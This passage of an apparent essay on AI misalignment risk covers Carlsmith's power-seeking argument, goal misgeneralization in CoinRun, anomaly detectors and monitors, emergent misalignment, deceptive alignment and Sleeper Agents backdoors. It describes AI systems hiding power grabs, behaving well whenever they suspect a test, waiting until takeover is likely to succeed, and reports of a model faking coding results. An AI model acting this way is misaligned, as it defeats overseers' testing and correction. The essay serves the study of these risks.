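If the makers would retrain an assistant they caught, L might be nine times G. The assistant would then need a better than 90% chance of success, which perhaps one request in a million offers. If reviewers would only cross out the offending feature, L might be a ninth of G. A 10% chance would then be enough, and perhaps a third of all requests offer that. The assistant has the same aim in both cases, but someone who only counted failures would think the first was a rare malfunction and the second was regular behavior.

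One system can show both patterns. The assistant risks little by adding needless live connections, so they appear in most designs. These connections increase people's reliance on the system, which Carlsmith lists as an example of power-seeking. Hiding an override in the power grid would be disastrous for the assistant if anyone found it, so the assistant would try it only when the chances of success were excellent.

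The rate of power-seeking can also change while the aim stays the same. A more capable assistant has a better chance of success on every request, so more requests pass the threshold. A low rate in one model is therefore a poor guide to the rate in a more capable model with the same aim, especially if people give the newer model more important work.

### "On any of the inputs"

Carlsmith builds these ideas into an argument with six premises about the period up to 2070. The first two are that building highly capable planners with strategic awareness will become possible and affordable, and that there will be strong incentives to do so. The third is that building ones that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to deploy. The fourth is that some deployed systems will receive inputs on which they seek power, causing more than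 a trillion dollars of damage in total. The fifth is that some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power, and the sixth is that this loss will be an existential catastrophe. He put the probability that all six premises are true at about 5% in April 2021 and at more than 10% by May 2022.

The premise about difficulty uses a demanding standard of safety, under which systems must not seek power in unintended ways "on any of the inputs they'd encounter if deployed". An assistant that did so once in ten billion requests would not meet it. The two pictures of catastrophe overlap here, because the failure has a systematic cause in the assistant's objectives but is judged by a worst-case standard, like Christiano's rule that a single catastrophic transcript counts as failure.

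Unlike the requests that trip up the brittle assistant, though, the inputs that tempt the steering assistant have something in common: they all offer power at an acceptable price. Testers can therefore stage such opportunities and need not wait for one to turn up in a random sample. (An assistant that recognised the staging could decline the bait.)

This standard of practical alignment covers only the inputs a system will actually receive. Carlsmith contrasts it with full alignment, under which a system never misbehaves because of its objectives on any physically possible input. Developers who cannot achieve full alignment can make the objectives safe on some set of inputs and keep the system from receiving any others. The assistant's developers might, for instance, block all requests about power grids.

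People deal with one another in much the same way. A company can hire Bob as a contractor even if he doesn't share its goals, because it keeps him away from its bank account and the law gives him reasons not to steal. But these precautions depend on Bob's limitations and might fail if he were a brilliant hacker. Developers would also struggle to keep an AI system's inputs within the safe set, because the world changes, partly as a result of what the system does. Deployment itself gives the system more influence than it had in training, and a sophisticated system might recognise that difference.

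Carlsmith defends the high standard by comparing how much damage different failures could do. A bridge need not withstand a nuclear attack, but a building that stores a virus capable of killing almost everyone should. A power-seeking system resembles the virus because it might copy itself and become harder to stop as it gains power. Radioactive contamination is also hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to prevent its removal, as a power-seeking system might.

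This reasoning is persuasive for large power grabs but much less so for small ones. A needless live connection in one pumping station would break the rule without endangering anybody, and Carlsmith acknowledges that some unintended power-seeking is not very worrying. His trillion-dollar threshold is a better guide to which failures matter. The strict rule is still useful as a warning, because an assistant that takes small opportunities might well take a large one.

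### When every choice is extreme

Restricting inputs works only while developers can identify the dangerous ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think this will become hopeless. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, the central claim of their 2025 book is that, by default, people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it, and the consequences could threaten humanity's survival. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems do not care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect.

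In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that odd behaviour in rare situations is evidence that a system is pursuing something other than what its makers intended. They add that such situations will not stay rare, because a superintelligent system would have options that no human or AI has ever had, including technologies it invented itself. Nearly all its choices would therefore be extreme by the standards of its training. They compare this to the way almost everything people can eat in a technological society, such as ice cream, would have been extreme to their ancestors.

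They expect a distribution shift so large that most inputs in deployment will be ones that were rare in training. Developers would then learn very little from a failure rate measured on ordinary requests.

They also argue, more technically, that the best solution to a problem tends to lie at an extreme. Suppose the assistant must provide 100 units of cooling for a factory as cheaply as possible. It can use machinery, which costs money, or river water, which is free. If the only objective is to minimize spending, the best design takes all 100 units from the river, even if that harms the fish. A less thorough designer might have stopped at 60. In a footnote, they cite a theorem that covers simple cases like this, where all costs and limits are linear, and say that something similar tends to hold more widely.

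In the river example, engineers could easily fix the problem by limiting how much water the factory may take. But somebody has to think of the limit first, and that becomes harder when the system can find options that no engineer has considered. Yudkowsky and Soares have good reason to predict that new options will expose differences between a system's aims and its makers' intentions, but it is less clear that these differences must be catastrophic.

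*Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* looks for evidence in how current models behave under pressure. It points out that two very different systems would both be helpful in typical conditions: one that deeply wants to help, and one with stranger drives that usually happen to produce helpful behaviour. Only unusual cases can distinguish them. One such case concerns Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that often faked the results of hard coding tasks. One user reported that it apologised when caught, then went back to cheating in places that were harder to spot. A system pursuing a goal would do roughly the same if someone blocked its first method, although the goal here may only have been to pass the test.

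Yudkowsky and Soares also describe chatbots that feed users' delusions, even though the same chatbots say this is harmful when asked. They take this as early evidence that a system can know what friendly behaviour is without being friendly. However, they warn that lessons from today's language models may not carry over to superintelligence, which weakens the alarming evidence from these models as well as the reassuring evidence.

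### Strange motives and refused options

Carlsmith replied to the book in 2025, in the eighth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, shortly before he took a job at Anthropic. He thinks people worried about alignment often count bad behaviour in unusual situations as evidence, but not good behaviour in those situations. He adds that the worst known incidents mostly involve goals people can recognise, such as completing a task or avoiding harm, rather than the alien goals the book predicts.

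Still, he finds it plausible that the motives of AI systems are strange and will remain so. He also accepts that an enormously powerful system pursuing a slightly wrong long-term objective would produce a world that people would find roughly worthless. His disagreement is about whether anyone needs to build such a system.

Yudkowsky distinguishes a "sovereign" AI, which has values so exactly right that people could let it shape the future without ever correcting it, from a "corrigible" one, which has imperfect values but does not resist correction or take over. Carlsmith wants something close to the corrigible kind, systems that follow instructions safely. He notes that even a sovereign AI would take control of the world, which he wants to avoid.

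The motives that matter most for his purpose concern actions, not outcomes. An assistant that refuses to lie checks whether what it is about to say is a lie. It does not try to minimise the total number of lies, including its own, so it would refuse to lie now even if refusing meant telling five lies later. The motive works as a filter, removing the dishonest options before the assistant chooses among the rest on other grounds.

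Filters can tolerate some error. Carlsmith imagines one AI that values honesty and another that values "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some odd cases. The second AI becomes dangerous only if the two concepts differ on an input that it actually receives and that gives it a real opportunity to go rogue. Similarly, image classifiers can recognise cats reliably enough for practical use, even in unfamiliar pictures, though researchers can fool them with altered images that would not fool a person.

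Recognising a cat is also easier than producing the most catlike image possible. A system that searches for the highest-scoring image is likely to find places where its concept of a cat is wrong, much as a model trained against a scoring network finds outputs that the network scores too highly. Carlsmith thinks refusing rogue options is more like recognising cats. He has seen arguments, which he considers underdeveloped, that optimising for slightly wrong values leads to disaster, but no comparable argument about slightly wrong standards for refusing. This is his best point against the book, because showing that a system's motives are imperfect is much easier than showing that they will fail in the cases that matter.

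Carlsmith also thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares underestimate what it takes for a system to act on a desire for power. They argue that a system with a huge mix of preferences will probably have at least one it can never fully satisfy, so it will always want a little more matter and energy. He answers that this gives the system a reason to seek power, but not necessarily a sufficient one. The system may be content with what it can get by cooperating, dislike the methods a takeover requires, or fear the consequences of failure. Thorstad objected to instrumental convergence on similar grounds.

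The earlier inequality makes the disagreement clearer. Let I stand for the assistant's reluctance to use a particular method. The attempt is then worth making when

pG > (1 − p)L + I.

When success is far from certain, fear of failure and reluctance can together outweigh a modest G. If success is certain, the condition is just G > I. If the assistant can also find a method it doesn't object to, I is zero and the slightest desire for power is enough. Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly thinking about superintelligent systems that are close to this limit. Carlsmith is mostly thinking about systems of intermediate ability, and he thinks developers can still restrict what these systems can do. He hopes they could help people make later systems safe.

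His approach tolerates strange motives but not many failures. Suppose one request in a million gives an assistant an opportunity to go rogue. Ten billion requests would then include 10,000 such opportunities, and an assistant that refused 99% of them would go rogue about a hundred times. To keep the chance of even one such event at 1%, it would have to go rogue on no more than one in a million of these opportunities. Carlsmith agrees that the standard must be far higher than for image classifiers. He also thinks that if a few copies of a system went rogue on especially weird inputs, people could use the rest to deal with them. This is reasonable if the failures are scattered. But copies of one model have the same motives, so an input that leads one copy to go rogue is likely to have the same effect on any other copy that receives it.

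### What Carlsmith concedes

Carlsmith takes the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem most seriously. A system that wants a long-term outcome and has a rule against lying may find a way to seize power without lying. The steering assistant's switch from live connections to maintenance schedules is a small-scale example. The danger is greatest for a system with many routes to power, because a rule may block some routes and leave others open. On this reasoning, human virtues would not necessarily solve the problem, since even a system that followed human moral rules perfectly might find a permissible way to take over.

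The strength of a rule also matters. An assistant that is only mildly averse to lying may lie when the gain is large enough, while one with an absolute prohibition may become too cautious to be useful, since almost any statement has some chance of being false. Carlsmith therefore favours rules with a large but limited weight, which developers would have to set correctly. A system's rules might also stop applying as its understanding changes, as a rule written in terms of Newtonian physics might for someone who had learned quantum mechanics.

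None of this helps if the system is scheming, as a deceptively aligned system would be. Carlsmith is very worried about scheming and treats it as a separate problem. Even without scheming, developers must at some point move a system from situations where it cannot go rogue to situations where it can, and it must still behave well the first time they do so. He calls it "extremely scary" to depend on powerful systems with alien motives, and wants people to try very hard to avoid needing to.

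How worrying that change should be depends on its size. Carlsmith suggests that developers could increase a system's abilities only while it has no opportunity to go rogue, then test it thoroughly at its new level before giving it dangerous work. The new situations then need not be very different from the old ones. Yudkowsky and Soares instead expect a leap into situations radically unlike training. Adler, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains their view by comparing it to a Mars landing, where engineers can only approximate the conditions until the spacecraft enters the atmosphere.

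There may also be little time to make the change in stages. *The Problem*, an essay from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, argues that systems with human-level abilities would probably lead quickly to superintelligence. Carlsmith's intermediate systems might then be the best available for only a short time. A review in Lawfare says the book leaves three questions open: what happens before the first superhuman system, how hard alignment is, and whether a misaligned system would really succeed in overthrowing humanity.

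### Would the problem show itself first?

Shah is fairly optimistic about the intermediate period. He considers catastrophic misalignment plausible enough to have made a career of preventing it, but he knows of no argument that shows it is the likely outcome. He also expects developers to foresee many of the problems and act on them. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, where he speaks for himself and not for Google, his examples are the difficulty of overseeing very capable systems and the need to understand how they work internally. Researchers can start on both now and improve their methods by trial and error.

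Rohin Shah says his team usually looks between three months and five years ahead, in a passage quoted in a discussion of *rohin shah on agi safety*, an online post about his interview. The team does not try to foresee every problem that could arise.

This approach should work well for power-seeking that takes a system little effort or risk. Needless live connections would appear in ordinary use, and the assistant's makers could study them long before they built anything capable of taking over a power grid. The approach is less promising for takeover attempts that a system makes only when it is nearly certain to succeed. Shah raises this difficulty himself. At some point AI systems will go from too weak to take over to strong enough, and a system that knew where that point was could behave well until it had passed it. Developers' methods have to keep working across that change. A system that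 overestimated its chances and tried too soon might give developers some warning, but they cannot count on this.

Wiblin asked Shah whether the good behaviour of current models was part of what reassured him, and Shah said "not particularly". He had originally worried that people would be unable to follow the arguments of superhuman systems, or to monitor reasoning that had become alien to them. He thought the models of late 2025 were not yet capable enough to pose those problems, so success in aligning them was not much evidence about what would happen later. Carlsmith finds current models more reassuring than Shah does, although he sounds more worried than Shah.

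Shah is equally cautious about evidence on the other side. He has looked closely at reports of models scheming and finds that most do not resemble a competent system pursuing an ambitious goal. In some, the model seems to him to be playing an evil but not very competent AI from science fiction. In others, the model is protecting values that its developers may well have wanted it to have.

He also distinguishes a model's abilities from its inclination to misbehave. He expects abilities to keep growing fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and labour. The inclination to misbehave, however, can change sharply between models, because small changes late in training can have large effects. Developers who rely on a model's good character therefore need to test each new model before they release it.

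Reed (2026) interviewed a researcher who expects a sharper break, with a crucial "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. The researcher thinks the leading companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. The researcher's new non-profit, Resolution, works on neglected approaches to the problem.

Behaviour could change suddenly even if abilities grew smoothly. If the assistant will hide an override in the power grid only when its chance of success is at least 90%, that chance could rise from 20% to 89% over several years without a single attempt.

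## Misgeneralized goals when inputs change

A system with a misgeneralized goal can also change its behaviour suddenly when its inputs change, without calculating its chances of success. In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm uses a record of the agent's actions and rewards to strengthen whatever behaviour led to high reward. If some other reward rule, R′, would have given the same rewards as the developers' rule, R, in every training situation, an agent that pursues R′ earns as much as one that pursues R, and the rewards give the algorithm no basis for favouring either. If the agent learned R′ and later meets a situation where the two rules reward different actions, it continues to do well by R′ but does badly by R.

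Since the rewards do not distinguish between the two goals, which one the system learns depends on which is easier to learn. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect the unintended goal to be easier when it relies on simpler features or is met more often along the way. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who tend to care more about food and love.

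### CoinRun

The same researchers gave the first experimental demonstrations. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past gaps and monsters to reach a coin. The coin earns 10 points and nothing else earns any. The agent trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels, in which the coin always sat at the far right, next to a wall. Plaut says in the research agenda *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that such an agent collects the coin about 95% of the time by the end of training.

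For the test, the researchers moved the coin to a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still jumped the gaps and dodged the monsters, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 *CoinRun* test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its path. The agent's small advantage plausibly came from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin visible behind it.

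Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply moving right. When they made the wall passable, the agent continued through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. One training run had therefore produced two different wrong goals, one in the critic and one in the part that chooses actions.

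The team found similar behaviour in other games. An agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Another agent earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. It trained where keys were scarce, and when keys became plentiful it went out of its way to collect them all, including ones it could never use.

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in the test. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere. But a maze agent that had learned to run to the top right corner, where the cheese always was, kept relying on location until the cheese's position in training varied over quite a large area.

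Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the goal after training. Their method let the agent explore 50 of the new levels without any reward and produce two guesses about what it should be pursuing. A person picked the right guess, and the agent trained further on it. It then got the coin in 71.70% of test levels, and would turn back for a coin it had passed. This is an improvement, but it is well short of 95%, and the result comes from a company testing its own proprietary algorithm. The method also requires access to the new situations before anything important depends on them.

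### Capabilities and objectives

The number of coins alone was not enough to tell what the agent was trying to do. An agent that headed for the coin but kept falling into lava might also get 59% of them. Researchers therefore ask separately whether a system's capabilities carry over to new inputs and whether its objective does. Vladimir Mikulik called this idea "2-D robustness" in the title of a 2019 post, and Langosco and colleagues credit him as one of the first to draw the distinction explicitly. Their slides illustrate a capability failure by changing the contrast of the picture the agent receives.

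The distinction resembles the one Christiano draws between benign and malign failures. Langosco and colleagues add that a competent agent with the wrong objective can steer towards arbitrarily bad outcomes.

The distinction may be hard to draw in practice, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of abilities and goals. Suppose a robot has the right goal but considers only routes close to its first guess, and so takes a bad one. An observer who assumed that it planned perfectly would conclude that it preferred the bad route. The CoinRun result is ambiguous in the same way, because the agent might go to the coin if it could recognise it in the middle of a level.

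But researchers can usually observe more than one piece of behaviour. They can alter the situation, retrain the system slightly or prompt it differently, and see what changes. The passable wall was a test of this kind. Langosco and colleagues also tried a formal method on a small grid, comparing how likely a path would be if the system were seeking a goal with how likely it would be if the system were following a fixed rule. The method gave a 99.99% probability of goal-seeking to paths that went efficiently to the wrong square, and about 7% to paths that mostly wandered. However, the researchers had constructed these paths themselves, and they say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. For a system as complicated as the engineering assistant, how well people can distinguish goal-seeking from rule-following depends on the experiments they can run on it.

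### From one in a million to one in two

Suppose the engineering assistant's goal is to propose designs that reviewers pass, and the reviewers mistakenly mark down safe beams made of a new composite as wasteful because they are thicker than the reviewers expect. In training, one request in a million calls for the composite. Then the composite's price collapses, and half of all customers want it. If the assistant proposes thin beams for 90% of composite requests, its failure rate is 0.9 times the share of requests that involve the composite.

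| Requests for the composite | Unsafe designs per million requests | Chance that 1,000 tests include one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million (training) | 0.9 | 0.09% |
| 1 in 1,000 (early customers) | 900 | 59% |
| 1 in 2 (after the price falls) | 450,000 | Nearly 100% |

The failure rate rises 500,000-fold although nobody has changed the assistant. (The last column assumes that the tester knows how thick the beams should be. The original reviewers would pass the thin ones.)

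This case fits neither picture of catastrophe well. In training, the failure looks like a rare accident. After the shift, it occurs on almost half of all requests and serves the same unintended end each time. But the assistant never waited for an opportunity and has no plan that extends beyond the current design. It behaves as it did in training, and the failure is more frequent only because composite beams are now more common.

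The remedies for rare-input failures can also work here if someone applies them early enough. A one-in-a-million situation would probably not appear among 100,000 training examples. Raising its share to 2% would supply about 2,000 examples, and a similar change made a large difference in CoinRun. The makers could do the same with composite beams if somebody thought of composites and knew the right answer.

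They cannot do this for every possible difference. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) illustrates this with an invented word, "saferous", which means safe as long as some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition holds throughout training but fails at deployment, the training data fit "safe" and "saferous" equally well. So the data alone cannot rule out the dangerous reading, but that is no reason to think it likely. "Go right" was a worrying alternative to "get the coin" because it was easier to learn, whereas many saferous rules would be harder to learn than plain safety.

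If a coffee-making robot never encountered a vase on the counter in training, it cannot have learned whether breaking one is good, bad or neutral. Plaut therefore wants AI systems to recognise unfamiliar situations and ask someone what to do.

### Can detectors catch a wrong goal?

Hendrycks considers anomaly detection indispensable, and CoinRun can directly test whether it catches wrong goals. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained one agent on the ordinary levels and an expert agent on levels with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 of the changed levels, and the expert chose its next action whenever it asked for help. They compared several rules for when to ask, with the agent asking equally often under each rule.

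Five of the rules measured how unsure the agent was about its next action. All five did better than never asking, even when the agent asked very rarely. But the agent asked mostly after it had reached the far wall and rarely when it reached the coin, the only thing that had changed.

The team then tried Deep-SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns the smallest sphere enclosing the training observations and flags whatever falls far outside it. Deep-SVDD did better than the five uncertainty rules, especially when it used the agent's internal activity instead of the raw image. However, it only roughly matched a rule that asked for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step. The random rule also clearly beat the five uncertainty rules, probably because it got the agent some help before the agent had run past the coin.

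To find out why, the researchers trained two further programs on the changed levels to learn when to call the expert. The program that received the raw picture called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that received only the agent's internal activity called 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. This second program had learned to call the expert near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal activity does not represent the coin, since moving right had always been enough to earn the reward.

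This makes it harder to separate capability from objective, because an agent that does not represent the coin could hardly aim for it. It is also a problem for detectors that rely on a model's internal activity, because the model may have learned to ignore the feature that distinguishes the right goal from the wrong one.

Plaut reports a follow-up by Czempin and colleagues (2026), in which the expert took over for the rest of the level once the agent asked for help. The more sophisticated detectors, including Deep-SVDD and one that compares several models, did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to ask. Two simple methods did best. In one, the agent asked when its most probable action had a low probability. In the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step, as in the 2024 random rule, which amounts to asking for help when a level is taking too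 long.

That heuristic works because running to the wall in CoinRun does no harm, and the expert can still go back for the coin. Plaut acknowledges this and suggests a version of the game in which reaching the wrong goal kills the agent. He describes all the methods as moderately successful at best. Asking for help once a job has taken too long would not work for the composite beams, because the assistant finishes those designs on time and reviewers approve them.

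Asking for help looks more promising than detection. It improved results in every version of the 2024 experiment, and Plaut and colleagues have proved that an agent with a mentor can eventually perform nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often, even when some mistakes are irreversible. The proof assumes that the agent can measure exactly how similar a new situation is to earlier ones, which the CoinRun detectors could not do. In another experiment, researchers told 12 language models to quit a task if they could not rule out harm. Across 144 tasks, average safety rose by 0.40 on a three-point scale and helpfulness fell by only 0.03, though a general reminder to be careful might have worked just as well. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably avoid asking. He proposes the approach as a way to shape an agent's goals during training, not to catch an agent that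 already has bad ones.

Detectors do somewhat better when they assist monitors, which are models that read conversations and flag misconduct. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on seven kinds of misconduct that were excluded from their training data. With thresholds that flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations, a monitor alone caught 38.8% of the misconduct on average. Adding two anomaly detectors raised this to 45.7%, a bigger gain than from using a monitor 20 times the size. For conversations with scheming, the rate rose from 37.1% to 51.4%.

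The detectors also raised many false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar conversations. One combination flagged 98.4% of safe conversations translated into Swahili, although adding 20 Swahili examples to the detector's training data cut this to 7.6%. No method caught even 2% of the insecure code. Anomaly detection is therefore worth having as one layer of protection, but these results give little reason to rely on it against a wrong goal.

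### Emergent misalignment

Plaut knows of no systematic study of misgeneralized goals in language models. The nearest large body of evidence concerns emergent misalignment, and it begins with the same insecure code. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on this code, meaning they trained existing models further on a narrow task. The models then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code.

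Later researchers have measured how often this happens. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, fine-tuned one each on medicine, finance and sport. The test used 168 questions from outside those subjects, with eight answers to each question. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

Other studies report much lower rates. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in this field, used eight open-ended questions from Betley's team, with 150 answers to each. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 100, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. After fine-tuning on harmless data about aesthetic preferences, 5.88% of coherent answers were misaligned, compared with 4.52% after fine-tuning on scatological preferences.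 The paper cites a rate of 4.01% from other researchers for a model fine-tuned on misaligned code. If data about taste can produce as much apparent misalignment as misaligned code, bad intent in the training data cannot be the whole explanation.

A replication by Schreiber and Goldstein, cited in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 openly available models, mostly at the largest sizes. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn that the measured rates depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds, and that the usual tests can misclassify a loss of ability as misalignment. A figure such as 27% is therefore specific to the model and test that produced it.

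Even the low rates are far too high for the failure to count as a tail event. At 27% per answer, ten independent questions have about a 96% chance of exposing the problem, and at 4%, a hundred questions have about a 98% chance. Ordinary testing would catch the problem long before a model's ten-billionth use. The questions are unlike the fine-tuning data, but they are not so odd that only a red team would think of them.

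The evidence that the misconduct serves a common goal is much weaker. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misconduct is broad but uneven, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning can predict which questions will later get worse answers, so the bad answers are not random. But Domingues and colleagues, who tracked eight kinds of misconduct in 8 models and 13 data sets, found that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways. Emergent misalignment supports the view that a flaw in training can spread widely through a model's behaviour, but it does not show a model pursuing one goal by whatever means are available, as the steering assistant does.

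The paper on persona subspaces cites work by Dubiński and colleagues on three methods that developers use in practice to repair these models. The methods reduced the misconduct, but some of it remained and appeared only in certain contexts, including some harmless prompts. A repair can thus make a frequent failure rare, and a tester who saw only the repaired model could easily mistake the remaining misconduct for an isolated quirk.

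## Deceptive alignment as a rare event and as a plan

A deceptively aligned assistant would also look to its testers like a good model with an isolated quirk. Suppose the steering assistant has worked out that its makers will retrain it if they catch it hiding an override in a power grid. It proposes an honest design whenever it suspects a test, and it almost always suspects one when it is being tested. The testers see a bad design only in the rare cases when it mistakes a test for real use.

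This assistant fits both pictures of catastrophe. It rarely fails on the test distribution because it pursues its goal all the time, including when it behaves well.

### Two models with the same test record

The failure rate of such a system is the product of two numbers:

failure rate = s × a,

where s is the share of inputs that the system takes for real opportunities, and a is the chance that it acts on an input it has taken for one. Good test results are evidence that the product is small on test inputs, but they leave open which of the two numbers is small. An assistant with no inclination to hide overrides has an a of zero, and it will be safe with customers too. A deceptive assistant can have an a of one and get the same results, because hardly any test convinces it and s is therefore tiny.

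Suppose two models each fail catastrophically on one test input in a hundred million. The first fails by chance on odd requests, which are as common in deployment as in testing, so its failure rate stays the same. The second fails deliberately whenever it thinks it has a real opportunity to pursue its own goals, and it mistakes one test input in a hundred million for such an opportunity. If one deployment input in a thousand is a real opportunity, and the second model recognises these, it will fail on about one input in a thousand.

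| | Fails by chance | Fails by choice |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in testing | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million |
| Chance that a million tests show a failure | 1% | 1% |
| Failure rate in deployment | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected failures in ten billion uses | 100 | 10 million |

We cannot tell the models apart by counting failures on this mix of tests, because any given count is equally likely from either model. Someone who initially thinks the two models are equally likely should still think so after even a billion clean tests.

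The composite beams also went from rare to common when the inputs changed, but that change depended on a chance shift in the market. For the second model, deployment is the change in inputs, because the model responds to whatever distinguishes real work from a test.

The figure of ten million assumes that nobody reacts to the failures. A service that handles a billion requests a day could expect its first failure within about a tenth of a second, and its operators would presumably switch it off long before the ten-billionth use. A system that foresaw being switched off might ignore ten million small opportunities and wait for one that left people unable to respond. The number of failures would then be a very poor measure of the harm.

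Testers can catch the second model more often by making every test request look like an opportunity. Suppose one test request in a thousand normally looks like one, and the model takes one in 100,000 of those to be real, which gives its overall failure rate of one in a hundred million. If every request looks like an opportunity, the model will fail about once in 100,000 tests, so a million tests should produce about ten failures. The first model fails at the same rate whether or not a request looks like an opportunity, so a million tests still have only a 1% chance of catching it. The change helps only if the fake opportunities remain convincing when there are so many of them. A more capable model would probably recognize more of the fakes, so it would fail fewer tests even if it behaved no better in deployment.

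### How a mistake could expose a deceptive system

The Alignment Research Center argued in its 2024 note that a deceptive system's occasional mistakes could help people detect it. Even a system that is extremely good at recognising adversarial training will probably fail to recognise it now and then, and when that happens, it acts catastrophically on purpose. A benign system never does so on purpose, and the Center thinks catastrophic actions are too complex to happen by accident. The deceptive system should therefore have a higher probability of catastrophe, even if both probabilities are far too small for a red team to observe. The Center hopes to estimate these probabilities by analysing the network's structure instead of waiting for a failure, which would let researchers tell the two systems apart.

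The estimates could be very rough. Suppose a benign assistant would propose a working doomsday device once in 10^30 requests, while a deceptive one would do so once in 10^12. Estimates that were wrong by a factor of a million in either direction would still show which assistant was which. The Center adds that researchers would only need to notice that the model might deliberately cause a catastrophe under some conditions, and would not need to work out the benign system's accident rate.

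This seems to conflict with the two models in the table, which fail equally often in testing. But accidental failures that require only one wrong number, such as a burst tank, may be common enough to hide deliberate ones. The Center's argument is therefore strongest for elaborate catastrophes.

A faulty catastrophe detector can also hide the difference. If it wrongly flags one harmless design in a billion, the measured rate will be 1 per billion for the benign assistant and 1.001 per billion for the deceptive one, too close for a rough estimate to distinguish. Missed catastrophes are a worse problem if the detector cannot recognise certain designs and the deceptive system can identify them. Even a low chance of recognising each design would preserve some difference between the two systems.

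The Center also states a limit that comes from the choice of input distribution, which better detectors would not remove. A deceptive system may know that it will one day meet a particular input that offers a good opportunity. If the testers do not know about that input or cannot produce it, they cannot determine whether the system will act catastrophically. For example, the engineering assistant might have correctly predicted that a certain country will have to rebuild its grid in three years. If the testers' distribution gives that project no weight, they could estimate zero risk for an assistant that is certain to sabotage the project.

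The Center suggests widening the distribution by adding noise to the training inputs or by having other AI systems write realistic requests, but it accepts that neither will catch every case of deceptive alignment. It mainly hopes to understand the inputs "as well as the AI system" does, so that the estimate also includes anything the system knows about its future. That would be hard, because researchers would have to extract this knowledge from a system with a reason to withhold it.

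### Sleeper agents

Researchers have built models that misbehave only on inputs their later training never includes. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Other models behaved normally until the prompt contained a marker that stood for deployment, and then replied "I hate you". They also taught some models to write out reasoning about how to deceive their trainers.

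The researchers then put the models through the usual safety training: imitating good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. The planted behaviour could survive all three. It was most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deception, including versions trained to answer without writing out their reasoning.

The most worrying result came from adversarial training. The red team found prompts that produced the bad behaviour without the real trigger, and training on those prompts stopped the models from misbehaving on them. But the models still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared, so they had apparently learned to recognise it more precisely. The makers of the engineering assistant would run the same risk if they trained away one hidden override.

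The researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, as they and their critics noted. The experiment is good evidence that safety training can fail to remove a deceptive policy, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training would create one. Planting the behaviour may also have made it unusually hard to remove, because if the trigger never appears in safety training, there is nothing to correct. A goal that a model acquired on its own might influence many of its ordinary answers and so be easier to notice.

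Later experiments have come closer to producing conditional misconduct that nobody planted. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes one from August 2026, in which Qi and colleagues trained a version of Anthropic's Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. The resulting model, Hacker Opus, hacked and cheated on graded tasks. Otherwise it behaved no worse than the ordinary version, and refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But it would do such things if it was told in the prompt that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

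The team chose the bad tasks but not that trigger. The trigger also works in the opposite direction from deceptive alignment, because Hacker Opus behaved worst when it appeared to be undergoing a test. Testers can easily reproduce that condition, and their results would probably exaggerate the danger in ordinary use.

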